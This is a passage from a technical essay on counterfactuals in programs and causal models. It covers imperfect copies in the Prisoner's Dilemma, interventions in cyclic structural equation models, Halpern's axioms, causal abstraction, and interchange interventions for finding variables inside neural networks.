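Comparing the two programs across many games would tell them apart, since the agent presumably defects in some games and the opponent never does. But it would also exclude an opponent that kernel engineers would recognise as a specialised clone, one that used a cut-down version of the agent's reasoning written only for this game.

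All three criteria also leave out opponents that resemble the agent without matching it exactly. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and makes the opposite move the other 20%. Cooperating then gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, while defecting gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent that looked only for perfect copies of itself would find none, treat the opponent's move as fixed, and defect.

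In this case we can split the opponent into a copy of the agent and a random process that sometimes reverses its move, and then override the copy. That doesn't work for an opponent who relies on an imperfect model of the agent, because the model may not compute the agent's function anywhere. Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear how a change to the agent's output should affect such an opponent.

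### Finding programs in the Game of Life

In the cases so far, the pieces of code to compare were given, but the physical world doesn't come divided into functions and calls. A commenter raised this objection using the Game of Life in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, which asks what would happen if an agent's program acted differently.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A program that simulates this world needs only that rule and the starting pattern. But some starting patterns work as computers that could run `fact`. The commenter asked what counts as a subprogram in this world, and whether a definition in terms of cells could also identify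 the programs running on the computers inside it.

When the computer in the grid computes three factorial, some pattern of live cells represents the 6. Changing those cells is an ordinary intervention, and the rule determines what happens next. The hard part is finding them. Whoever built the computer knows which regions serve as its memory and how they represent numbers, much as a compiler has a record of its inlined copies. Without this information, we would have to choose how to read the cells. If we allowed any reading, however contrived, almost any busy region could count as computing factorials, because the reading could do the arithmetic.

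A user called reavowed replied that this is a deep problem, which the post neither created nor claimed to solve. If a Game of Life somewhere in the world computes the decision function of an agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, that agent has to find the computation too.

The reply fairly defends one theory against the other, since both need a way to find instances and neither has one, but some theories need it less than others. Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory, which considers only what the agent's action would cause, already requires a model in which that action is a single variable. If the model describes the agent as a collection of transistors, it may be hard to say where the action is. But causal decision theory has to find only one agent's action, while overriding a function everywhere also requires finding every copy that nobody has pointed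 out. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent could avoid this requirement if it can search for proofs about its environment as a whole.

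## Interventions when variables depend on each other in a loop

Even if we know which variables to intervene on, an intervention may not have a single result when variables depend on each other in a loop. For example, the price of a product depends on how much of it people buy, which in turn depends on the price. An agent and a predictor that simulate each other also form a loop.

In a structural causal model, we can draw an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. The model is cyclic if some path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself, and acyclic otherwise. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that causal modellers often call acyclic models "recursive" and cyclic ones "non-recursive". Programmers use "recursive" in the opposite way, for a function that calls itself, such as the factorial.

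### Repairing a model and breaking it

In these three models, every variable is either 0 or 1.

| Equations | Solutions | Intervention | Solutions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := 1 − y, y := x | none | hold x at 1 | y = 1 |
| x := y, y := x | both 0, or both 1 | hold x at 1 | y = 1 |
| x := z(1 − x), z := 0 | x = 0 | hold z at 1 | none |

The first model has no solution, because if x is 0 then y is 0, which requires x to be 1, and if x is 1 then y is 1, which requires x to be 0. Holding x at 1 deletes the equation for x and leaves y := x, so the model now has a solution. In the second model, the intervention selects one of two solutions. The third model had a solution before the intervention, but holding z at 1 turns the equation for x into x := 1 − x, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

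The first two models are rings in which each variable either copies or reverses the one before it. Such a ring has two solutions if the number of reversals is even and none if it is odd. Holding any variable at a fixed value breaks the ring and leaves exactly one solution.

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, define a model by its equations, without including a solution. Every intervention therefore produces another model. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) points out that this is true even if the new model has no solution, or more than one. So being able to intervene on a variable in a loop doesn't guarantee that the intervention has a result.

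The result of an intervention also depends on which equation belongs to which variable. As algebra, the first model is the equations x + y = 1 and x = y, which we could equally well have written as x := y and y := 1 − x. Holding x at 1 would then make y 0 instead of 1. In a structural causal model, each equation has its own dependent variable, so setting x replaces the equation for x. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) introduces a more flexible kind of model, with separate nodes for variables and equations. If equations don't belong to variables, an intervention that sets x to 1 must also specify which equation it replaces.

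Bongers and colleagues' 2016 paper has an example of a loop that works only because another loop cancels it. A version with the values 0 and 1 has three equations:

- x := y
- y := 1 if exactly one of x and z is 1, and 0 otherwise
- z := x

Since z always equals x, it is never the case that exactly one of them is 1. So y is 0, which makes x and z 0 too, and this is the only solution.

| Intervention | Solutions |
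|---|---|
| None | x = 0, y = 0, z = 0 |
| Hold z at 1 | none |
| Hold z at 0 | x and y both 0, or both 1 |
| Hold z at 1 and y at 1 | x = 1 |

With z set to 1, y becomes the opposite of x while x still copies y. The third row is more surprising because it sets z to 0, the value z already had. The old solution still holds, but z no longer cancels the influence of x on y, so x and y now copy each other and a second solution appears.

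### Models that survive every intervention

To rule out such failures, Bongers and colleagues (2021) consider parts of a model. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a set of variables if the equations for that set have exactly one solution, whatever values the other variables take. When there are random external factors, exceptions with a total probability of zero don't count. The three-variable model is uniquely solvable as a whole, but not with respect to x and y, because their equations have two solutions when z is 0 and none when z is 1.

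If the model is uniquely solvable with respect to the variables we don't intervene on, then the model after the intervention has exactly one solution, whatever values we set the other variables to.

A model is simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every set of its variables. Bongers and colleagues prove that holding any variables of a simple model at any values gives another simple model. So every intervention gives exactly one probability distribution over the variables, as does every counterfactual that compares the actual case with an altered one. We can also remove variables from a simple model by substituting their solutions into the other equations, and interventions on the remaining variables will still have the same effects.

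All acyclic models with finitely many variables are simple, and so are some cyclic ones. Suppose z determines which of two variables copies the other:

- x := 1 if z is 0, and y if z is 1
- y := x if z is 0, and 0 if z is 1

Arrows run in both directions between x and y, but the two variables never copy each other at the same time. If z is 0, both are 1, and if z is 1, both are 0.

In a simple model, an intervention can affect only variables that the arrows lead to. This may sound obvious, but it isn't true of cyclic models in general. One of Bongers and colleagues' examples works like this when the variables are 0 or 1:

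- a := 0
- b := 0 if a equals c, and 1 − b otherwise
- c := c
- d := c

The equation for c allows either value, but if c differs from a, b has no possible value. We discard those cases, so the only solution has c equal to a. Holding a at 1 therefore changes c and d to 1, although no path leads from a to either of them.

Even when a model is simple, a process governed by its equations may never reach the solution. Halpern gives the example X := Y and Y := −X, where both variables can be −1, 0 or 1. The only solution is 0 for both, and every intervention also leaves exactly one solution. But suppose X and Y both start at 1 and we repeatedly compute both new values from the old ones. The pair goes from (1, 1) to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1), and never reaches (0, 0).

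*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) requires the equations to form a contraction, a stronger condition that excludes such cases. In a contraction, applying all the equations once brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. For instance, x := y/2 + 1 and y := x/2 halve the distance between any two states. Applying them repeatedly from any starting values converges to the only solution, x = 4/3 and y = 2/3.

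The paper proves that models satisfying this condition are simple. It also proves that solvability is preserved by interventions that multiply the result of a variable's equation by one number and add another, rather than fixing the variable. That can be true only if the multiplier is limited. Multiplying the right side of the equation for x in the example by 4 gives x := 2y + 4. Since y is x/2, this means x = x + 4, which has no solution.

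### Halpern's axioms when solutions aren't unique

Halpern's logic for cyclic models uses the same two symbols as Ibeling and Icard's logic for programs, but defines them over solutions instead of halting runs. [α]β means that β is true in every solution after the intervention α, and ⟨α⟩β means that β is true in at least one. If there are no solutions, [α]β is true for every β, as it is for a program that never halts.

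Both symbols are necessary. For x := y and y := x, every solution has x = 0 or x = 1, but not every solution has x = 0, and not every solution has x = 1. When solutions are unique, a statement like "every solution has x = 0 or x = 1" always implies either "every solution has x = 0" or "every solution has x = 1", so a simpler language is enough.

Besides ordinary logic, which Halpern applies to what is true in every solution, the axioms are:

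- In every solution, each variable has exactly one of its possible values.
- In every solution, a variable that we have set has the value we gave it.
- **Composition.** If some solution has W = w and certain values for other variables, then setting W to w as well leaves some solution with those same values.
- **Reversibility.** Suppose that setting V to v allows a solution with W = w, that setting W to w allows a solution with V = v, and that all the other variables have the same values in both. Then the same combination of values is a solution when we set neither V nor W.
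- If we set every variable but one, there is exactly one solution.
- What is true for one setting of the external factors doesn't restrict what can be true for another.

Halpern proves that these axioms are complete for models with a finite number of variables and values. The fifth axiom holds because no variable in Halpern's models appears in its own equation. The model x := z(1 − x) breaks this rule, but we can get the same behaviour with x := z(1 − y) and y := x.

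To get the logic of models with unique solutions, one adds the axiom that every intervention leaves exactly one solution. Adding another axiom that forbids loops of influence gives the logic of acyclic models. This second axiom must forbid loops of every length, because in some models with unique solutions, three variables influence each other in a circle but no two influence each other directly in both directions.

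Halpern remarks that composition would also be valid with "every solution" in place of "some solution", but the three-variable model from earlier is a counterexample. Without an intervention, z and x are both 0 in every solution. When we hold z at 0, x is 1 in one of the two solutions. In a cyclic model, composition guarantees that holding a variable at its actual value won't remove the actual solution, but not that this will remain the only solution.

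### Equilibria, time steps and runs

A model without a unique solution can be useful because, according to Halpern, its solutions can represent equilibria, such as the population sizes at which rabbits and wolves stay in balance. The process that leads to an equilibrium needn't contain a loop. The number of wolves this year depends on the number of rabbits last year, and the number of rabbits this year depends on the number of wolves last year, so the loop appears only when we leave out the dates. On this reading, an intervention holds a variable fixed permanently, and its result is the state in which the other variables settle. If there are several equilibria, the result may depend on where the system started.

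Alternatively, we can index the variables by time again. Geiger and colleagues mention that one can sometimes "unravel" a cyclic system into one that is acyclic through time. Each equation then uses values from the previous step, as in Gladyshev and colleagues' models, so the starting values determine the result even for x := 1 − y and y := x. If both start at 0, the pair (x, y) cycles through (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) forever.

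If the values stop changing, they solve the original equations, because applying the equations again gives the same values. But the unrolled model contains information that the original lacks. Suppose x := y and y := x, with both at 0, and we hold x at 1 until y has copied it. When we let go, both stay at 1. The loop stores the effect of the intervention, and computer memory uses similar loops to store bits. In the original model, letting go of x brings back both solutions, and nothing indicates which one the system is in.

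A third option is to write a program that looks for a solution, and to accept that it may never halt. The result then depends on details of the program that the equations don't contain. Here are two programs for x := 1 − y and y := x:

```
while x != 1 - y or y != x:
    x = 1 - y
    y = x
```

```
old = None
while old != (x, y):
    old = (x, y)
    x = 1 - y
    y = x
```

The first program stops when both equations are true, and the second stops when a round changes nothing. If x and y start at 0, neither program halts, which is consistent with the equations having no solution. Now suppose we hold x at 1 as Icard defined, by ignoring every write to it. The second program sets y to 1 and halts with the right answer after the next round changes nothing. The first also sets y to 1, but it runs forever because it keeps checking whether x equals 1 − y, which is false. An intervention on the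 equations would have deleted that equation, but ignoring writes to x leaves the test in place.

### Guessing and checking

If a model has several solutions, its equations don't determine how likely each one is. In *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) propose a rule for models with finitely many variables and values. They borrowed the idea from quantum teleportation, but it amounts to guessing and checking:

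1. Choose enough variables to cut every loop, and guess their values at random.
2. Compute all the variables from their equations, using the guesses wherever an equation needs one of the chosen variables.
3. Keep the run only if each guess matches the value computed for that variable.

The probability of a state is its share of the remaining runs. Ferradini and colleagues prove that these probabilities don't depend on where one cuts the loops. For x := y and y := x, every guess matches, so each solution has probability 1/2. For x := 1 − y and y := x, no guess matches, so the probabilities are undefined.

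The rule assigns a probability to every solution, but when the number of solutions depends on chance, it has the odd consequence that an intervention can affect things that happened before it. In one of their examples, x copies y, and a fair coin determines whether y copies x or reverses it. There are two solutions if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Guessing and checking discards every run with tails, so the chance of heads is 1. Holding x at 1 removes the loop and changes the chance of heads to 1/2, although x has no influence on the coin. In the first section, switching on the sprinkler by hand had no such effect on the weather.

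### Four answers about Alf's neighbours

Ibeling and Icard say that equations and programs handle loops in incompatible ways. Icard's program about Alf's neighbours, Bea and Cam, whose choices influence each other in a loop, shows how much they can differ. As equations, with "and" and "not" applied to 0 and 1, the four lines are:

- D := A and not C (Bea intends to help)
- E := A and not B (Cam intends to help)
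- B := D (Bea goes)
- C := E (Cam goes)

What would happen if we set A to 1, so that Alf was in trouble?

| Method | Result of setting A to 1 |
|---|---|
| Run the program once | both go |
| Solve the equations | exactly one goes, but it could be either |
| Unroll the equations, with the other variables starting at 0 | both go for two steps, neither goes for two steps, and so on forever |
| Guess and check | exactly one goes, with probability 1/2 for each |

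In the unrolled version, both neighbours see that nobody is going, set out, notice each other, turn back, and start again. The process never settles, although the equations have two solutions. If Bea had already intended to help and been on the way at the start, the process would have stayed in the solution where Bea helps.

The program's result depends on the order of its lines. If we move `B = D` to before Cam looks, Bea goes and Cam stays home, which is one of the two solutions.

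All four methods (solving, unrolling, running and guessing) give the same result once we also hold B at 1, because this cuts the only loop. Cam then does not intend to help and stays at home.

Unrolling is the best choice if we know the order of events and how long the intervention lasts. Solving for an equilibrium makes sense if the system settles and we have some idea of where it started. Running the program shows how that particular program behaves. The question "what would happen if Alf were in trouble?" doesn't specify which method to use, so we have to choose one when the intervention leaves a loop intact.

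### Infinitely many variables

An acyclic model is guaranteed to have exactly one solution only if it has finitely many variables. Consider an endless chain in which each variable copies the next (x₀ := x₁, x₁ := x₂, and so on). The chain has no loop, but it has two solutions, one with every variable at 0 and one with every variable at 1. Holding x₃ at 1 also makes x₀, x₁ and x₂ equal to 1, but the variables after x₃ can still be all 0 or all 1.

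An acyclic model can also have no solution. In a version of a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, each variable in an infinite sequence is 1 if all the later ones are 0, and 0 otherwise. If some variable is 1, all the later ones are 0. But then the next variable also has only 0s after it, so it should be 1, which is a contradiction. Every variable must therefore be 0, but then each should be 1, which is also a contradiction.

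We could repair a finite ring by holding one variable fixed. Here, holding any finite number of variables is not enough, because the variables after the last one we hold still contradict each other in the same way. But if we hold every tenth variable at 1, each remaining variable has a 1 somewhere after it and must be 0, so there is exactly one solution.

Ibeling and Icard's equation models avoid these problems because each equation refers only to variables at earlier times. Times are whole numbers starting at 0, so we can work out the values of the variables at time 0, then those at time 1, and so on. This gives exactly one solution under every intervention, even if a variable depends on infinitely many earlier ones.

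The endless chain is impossible in such a model, because x₁ must have an earlier time than x₀, x₂ an earlier time than x₁, and so on, so the times would have to decrease forever. But any finite part of the chain is possible. Ibeling and Icard use this to show a limit of any logic for these models. For each n, consider the statement "if xₙ₊₁ were held at 1, xₙ would be 1, and if it were held at 0, xₙ would be 0". For every finite set of these statements, some model makes them all true, but no model makes the whole infinite set true. Since a proof can use only finitely many premises, no proof can derive a contradiction from the infinite set.

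## When a function's output can be treated as a single causal variable

To intervene on three squared wherever a program computes it, we would have to treat several values in the computer's memory as one variable, with one equation to replace. An equilibrium price similarly stands for many separate prices, one for each moment after the market settles. The theory of causal abstraction, which compares a detailed model of a system with a coarser one, is the most exact account available of when we can treat several variables as one.

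A function's output can't always be treated as a single causal variable. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol. Researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total cholesterol in their blood. Some found that more cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which the paper describes as harmful and protective respectively. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. We can't say what a 10% rise in total cholesterol would do without specifying which type rises.

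### Two routes to the same result

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the exact transformation to describe the cases that do work. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, the condition is that, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

- L is the detailed, low-level model, and H is the coarse, high-level one.
- i is an intervention on L, taken from a list of allowed interventions. Doing nothing is normally on the list.
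- Run gives the values of all of a model's variables once we have made the intervention.
- τ (tau) translates a state of L into a state of H.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H.

Suppose one worker spends 60% of their wages in shop A and 20% in shop B, and another spends 10% in shop A and 70% in shop B. The coarse model has only total wages and total sales, with the equation sales := 0.8 × wages. The map τ adds up the two workers' wages and the two shops' sales separately.

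Let i set the wages to 100 and 200. There are two routes to a coarse result:

1. Run the detailed model, then translate. Shop A sells 60 + 20 = 80 and shop B sells 20 + 140 = 160, so total wages are 300 and total sales are 240.
2. Translate the intervention, then run the coarse model. The intervention becomes "set total wages to 300", and 0.8 × 300 = 240.

The routes agree for any other pair of wages too, because both workers spend 80% of what they earn. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for averages.

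If the second worker spent only 10% in shop A and 40% in shop B, wages of 100 and 200 would give total sales of 180, while wages of 200 and 100 would give 210. Total wages are 300 in both cases, so no equation for sales in terms of total wages can be right for both, which is the same problem as in the cholesterol example.

### Which interventions to allow

Setting only the first worker's wage doesn't determine total wages, so it has no counterpart in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, make the same point with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the coarse model contains only each group's total. It isn't clear which intervention on the totals would correspond to making voter 3 vote yes, so they don't allow interventions on individual voters.

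Rubenstein and colleagues also put two requirements on ω. Every intervention on the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that it can be carried out. And if we add to an intervention on the detailed model, its translation may add to the coarse intervention but not contradict it. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the coarse model contains only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, so we might translate it as "set the sum to 1". Setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0, which we would translate as "set the sum to 0". The second requirement rules this translation out, because we only added an intervention to the detailed model, yet the two coarse interventions contradict each other.

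The condition is easy to meet when few interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one run with non-zero probability.

Another of their examples is relevant to functions with several instances. Two models each have variables X₁ and X₂, which can be 0 or 1. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, and in the second the two are independent. We allow only interventions on X₁ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If we translate "set X₁ to 1" as "set both to 1", the results always match. Each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X₁ influences X₂ only in the first.

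Beckers and Halpern avoid this by deriving ω from τ instead of choosing it freely. An intervention on L corresponds to an intervention on H if τ maps the states of L compatible with the first exactly onto the states of H compatible with the second. In the example, τ leaves all values unchanged, so "set X₁ to 1" can only correspond to itself, and the second model doesn't allow that intervention.

### One group for each coarse variable

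Beckers and Halpern give a series of increasingly strict definitions. The last is constructive abstraction, which they expected to be the most common in practice. It is an exact transformation in which each coarse variable has its own group of detailed variables and its own map from the values of that group to a single value. The groups don't overlap, and the coarse model ignores any detailed variables outside them.

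Beckers and Halpern give an example in which the groups overlap. A grid has 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and a coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too. We therefore can't set one count without restricting the other. The same is true of the factorial and book-ordering functions once a compiler has merged them.

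A group can also consist of one variable's values at different times. The equations x := y/2 + 1 and y := x/2, from the section on loops, settle at x = 4/3 and y = 2/3 if we apply them repeatedly. The detailed model has a separate x and y for each step and contains no loop. The coarse model has a loop between one X and one Y, the values that x and y settle at. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that such a coarse model is an exact transformation if the allowed interventions hold a variable at the same value at every step. If we hold x at 2 throughout, y settles at 1, and the coarse equation for Y also gives 1.

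Other definitions are still in use. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) report no consensus on which one suits which situation. They propose a stricter form of constructive abstraction, which compares the results of interventions and also compares each equation of the coarse model with the parts of the detailed model that carry it out.

### A circuit inside a small network

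Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a circuit that takes two pairs of bits and tests whether the bits are equal in both pairs or in neither. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

- B₁ := 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ := 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise
- C := 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

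The detailed model is a neural network with 13 variables: four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and one output. Each unit adds up weighted values from the row before and replaces a negative total with 0. The first hidden row computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative results replaced by 0. Let p be the sum of the first two of these units and q the sum of the last two. For inputs of 0 and 1, p is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it isn't, and the same holds for q and the second pair.

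The second hidden row computes p − q, q − p, p and q, again replacing negative results with 0. The output combines them into |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q, or 0 if that is negative. The weights on p and q have to be negative for the network to work. If p and q are equal, the output is 0, and if one is 0 and the other is 1, the output is 0.01.

Nothing in the network looks much like a gate, but we can group its variables. The first two hidden units form the group for B₁, which is 1 if they are equal. The next two form the group for B₂. C is 1 if the output is 0. The second hidden row belongs to no group.

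The table shows what happens for the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, where the first pair is equal and the second isn't.

| Intervention on the first two hidden units | Network output | C according to the network | C according to the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (they are 0 and 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set to 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set to 5 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third rows set B₁ to 0 in two different ways, and both give the same result as the circuit. In the last row the two units are equal, so B₁ should be 1, but the network behaves as if the first pair were unequal. The network never produces 5 and 5 from inputs of 0 and 1, so we can leave B₁ undefined there. The maps in a constructive abstraction may be partial, meaning they don't have to give a value for every state. Geiger and colleagues restrict interventions to values the network reaches for some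 input.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) built a larger network that compares pairs of shapes instead of bits. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs. Each test of an intervention on both intermediate variables at once combines an input with two others that supply the new values, which gives 81³ = 531,441 cases. They confirmed with code that the network and the algorithm always agree.

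### Three squared as one variable

We can apply the same definition to a function with several instances, although what follows is an application and not a result from the literature. The four-line program from the first section computes three squared in three places. To make the result easier to read, let its last line subtract `z` from `x` instead of testing whether they are equal. The detailed model is:

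- x := 9 (the first call to `f(3)`)
- s := 9 (the second call, which has no name in the program)
- y := s + 1
- t := 3 + 3
- z := t + 3
- d := x − z

The coarse model has a single variable F for three squared:

- F := 9
- Y := F + 1
- D := 0

The last equation means that x minus z is always 0. *Causal Abstraction* breaks every grouping into three operations. Here, we first drop t, then merge x, s and z into one variable whose values are triples. Finally, we shorten each triple to a single value, so that (9, 9, 9) becomes 9 and (10, 10, 10) becomes 10. A triple such as (10, 9, 9) gets no value, so F is defined only when all the copies are equal.

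Setting F to 10 means setting x, s and z to 10 together. The detailed model then gives y = 11 and d = 0, and the coarse model gives Y = 11 and D = 0. The two models also agree when F is set to any other number. As in the first section, writing 10 into z does not change how addition works.

Now suppose we overlook z and group only x and s. Setting F to 10 leaves z at 9, so d is 1, but the coarse model still gives 0. In an ordinary run, d is 0 in both the program and the coarse model, so the mistake shows up only when we intervene.

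| Variables in the group | d after setting F to 10 | Coarse equation D := 0 | Coarse equation D := F − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, s and z | 0 | passes | fails |
| x and s | 1 | fails | passes |

The smaller group is also a constructive abstraction when paired with the right equation. It corresponds to overriding every call to `f(3)`, while the larger group corresponds to changing three squared wherever it occurs. The definition makes both operations exact but doesn't determine which one to use.

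We also have to forbid setting x alone, because that would leave the copies unequal and F without a value. *Causal Abstraction* normally counts the condition as false in such a case. Deriving ω from τ, as Beckers and Halpern do, would not exclude this intervention. When x is 10, F has a value only if s and z are also 10, so "set x to 10" would count as "set F to 10". Beckers and Halpern don't face this problem because their maps give a value for every state. Geiger, Harding and Icard solve it by allowing only interventions on whole groups.

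The restriction to values that occur for some input causes a further difficulty. This program has no inputs, and the three copies are 9 in every run, so we could only set F to 9. To set it to 10, we have to extend the map to a state that never occurs. The extension is obvious for numbers. But if the copies were two agents of different designs that cooperate in every run, we could not learn from any run which pattern in each agent's memory amounts to defecting.

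### What the grouping requires

For a coarse model in which everything that depends on three squared follows F, the program has to meet several conditions:

- **We know the whole group.** One missing instance, such as z, can make a coarse equation wrong.
- **We set all the copies together.** If they have inputs, we have to group those as well. In a program with `x = f(n)` and `s = f(m)`, where `n` and `m` are both 3, changing only `n` to 4 makes x 16 and leaves s at 9, so F has no value.
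- **Nothing outside the group computes the value again.** The section on faults recomputed three squared as `3*f(4) - 3*f(5) + f(6)`. If the program compares this with x, the comparison fails once we set F to 10.
- **Nothing outside the group reads the code.** A routine that interprets the source code of `f` with the input 3 still gets 9. We could add its result to the group. But a routine that reads the code and prints "this function multiplies its input by itself" contains no 9 that we could change to 10, and what it prints is false of a function that returns 10 for 3.

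A program that breaks the last two conditions may still have a good coarse model. The extra computation might not affect anything in the coarse model, or we could include its effect in the equations, as D := F − 9 does for z. But three squared would then no longer be 10 everywhere in the model.

Even if a program meets all the conditions, the coarse model describes only what happens when we set the copies together. When the two agents with the same code played the Prisoner's Dilemma in the section on overriding a function everywhere, cooperating came out ahead in a model with one variable for both moves, while defecting came out ahead in a model with a variable for each. Each model is accurate for its own interventions. Joint interventions can't settle which model an agent should use, because their results are the same whether or not one variable influences the other, as Beckers and Halpern's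 example of X₁ and X₂ shows. Causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to "if both agents had defected", but whether an agent considering defecting should ask that question is a matter for decision theory.

### Testing a group and finding one

The definition can be used to check whether a detailed model, a coarse model and a proposed translation between them are compatible, but not to find the translation. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among all the exact transformations of a model.

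Trying every possibility is impractical for all but the smallest programs, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which of 1,000 intermediate values belong to F. A compiler that records where it copied a function can identify some of the values that belong, and so can a programmer who recognises a sum such as 3 + 3 + 3. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) treats finding an abstraction as a separate problem and requires the two routes to agree for any candidate. For neural networks, researchers also disagree about which translations to permit, because very flexible ones make the test too easy to pass.

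Interventions on variables outside the group can show that something is missing. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds a dummy variable to the coarse model to represent interventions on the detailed variables that the translation leaves out. The dummy has no equation and no values of its own. In our program, suppose we have left out z and now set it to 10. Nothing in the coarse model changes, so D remains 0, but d becomes −1. The mismatch shows that z affects d, but not that z is an instance of three squared, since any other overlooked cause of d would also produce a mismatch.

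### Coarse models that are nearly right

Few coarse models in science are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures how far a coarse model is from exact by taking the distance between the results of the two routes for each allowed intervention and each setting of the external factors. If the largest distance is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction, and if α is 0, it is exact. The paper leaves the choice of distance open because one researcher may care about an error that another can ignore.

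One can also average the errors, as in an example from *Causal Abstraction*. The detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the coarse one adds only multiples of ten, so the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the coarse model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, but the largest is 10.

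An average can also take into account how someone is likely to carry out a coarse intervention. Beckers and colleagues point out that we could in theory set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no heater works that way. So they assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out an intervention. In the wages example, suppose the first worker spends 80% of their wages and the second spends 50%, and the coarse model says that sales are 65% of total wages. If total wages are 300, the model predicts sales of 195. This is correct if the two earn the same, but 45 too low if the first worker earns everything and 45 too high if the second does.

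Leaving z out of the group and keeping D := 0 is a poor approximation by this measure. The error is 1 when we set F to 10 and 91 when we set it to 100, so it is unbounded unless we limit the values of F.

The approximation can be more useful for an imperfect copy, such as Soares and Fallenstein's opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise makes the opposite move. A coarse model that treats the two moves as one variable gives a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while the true averages are 1.6 and 1.4. Each payoff is off by 0.4, but because the coarse payoffs are 1 apart, errors of less than 0.5 can't reverse their order, and cooperating is still better. If the opponent copied the move only 70% of the time, the errors would be 0.6. Cooperating would then average 1.4 and defecting 1.6, so the coarse model would rank the worse move first.

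## Overwriting values inside neural networks

A network trained to add numbers may or may not carry the one as people do. Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside it, but none of those numbers is labeled "carry", and the network's answers alone don't show whether it uses one. To find out, researchers apply the theory of causal abstraction. They guess which numbers store the carry, overwrite them, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the guess were right.

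### Copying a value from one run into another

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets part of a system to the value it takes when the system runs on a different input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum 17 + 25 as an example. The proposed algorithm sets the carry to 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, then adds the carry to the tens digits.

1. Run the network on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and save the numbers that supposedly represent it.
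2. Run the network on 17 + 25, where the carry is normally 1, but replace those numbers with the saved ones.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. With a carry of 0, the tens digits give 1 + 2 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the answer is 32.
4. Check whether the network also answers 32 instead of 42.

A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the altered network and the altered algorithm give the same output.

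We can calculate the accuracy by hand for the 13-variable network from the previous section, which tests whether the bits are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. Its first two hidden units together represent B₁, which is 1 if the bits in the first pair are equal. Copying both units always gives the result the circuit predicts, so the accuracy is 100%. Now suppose we overlook the second unit and copy only the first, which is 1 when the first pair is (1, 0) and 0 otherwise.

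| First pair in the run we alter | Correct results when copying from each of the four possible pairs |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 of 4 |
| (1, 1) | 3 of 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 of 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 of 4 |

The accuracy is 11/16, or 69%. In the first three rows, the test fails when we copy from (0, 1), because only the second unit registers that this pair is unequal. In the last row, the second unit stays at 1, so the network treats the pair as unequal whatever we copy.

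If we copied nothing, the accuracy would still be 50%, because half of the replacements wouldn't have changed B₁. We therefore have to compare a score with the one we would get without finding the variable.

### A benchmark for finding variables

In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons. Suppose one neuron contains a + b and another contains a − b. If a is 1 and b is 2, the neurons contain 3 and −1. To change a to 5 without changing b, we have to overwrite both neurons, with 7 and 3.

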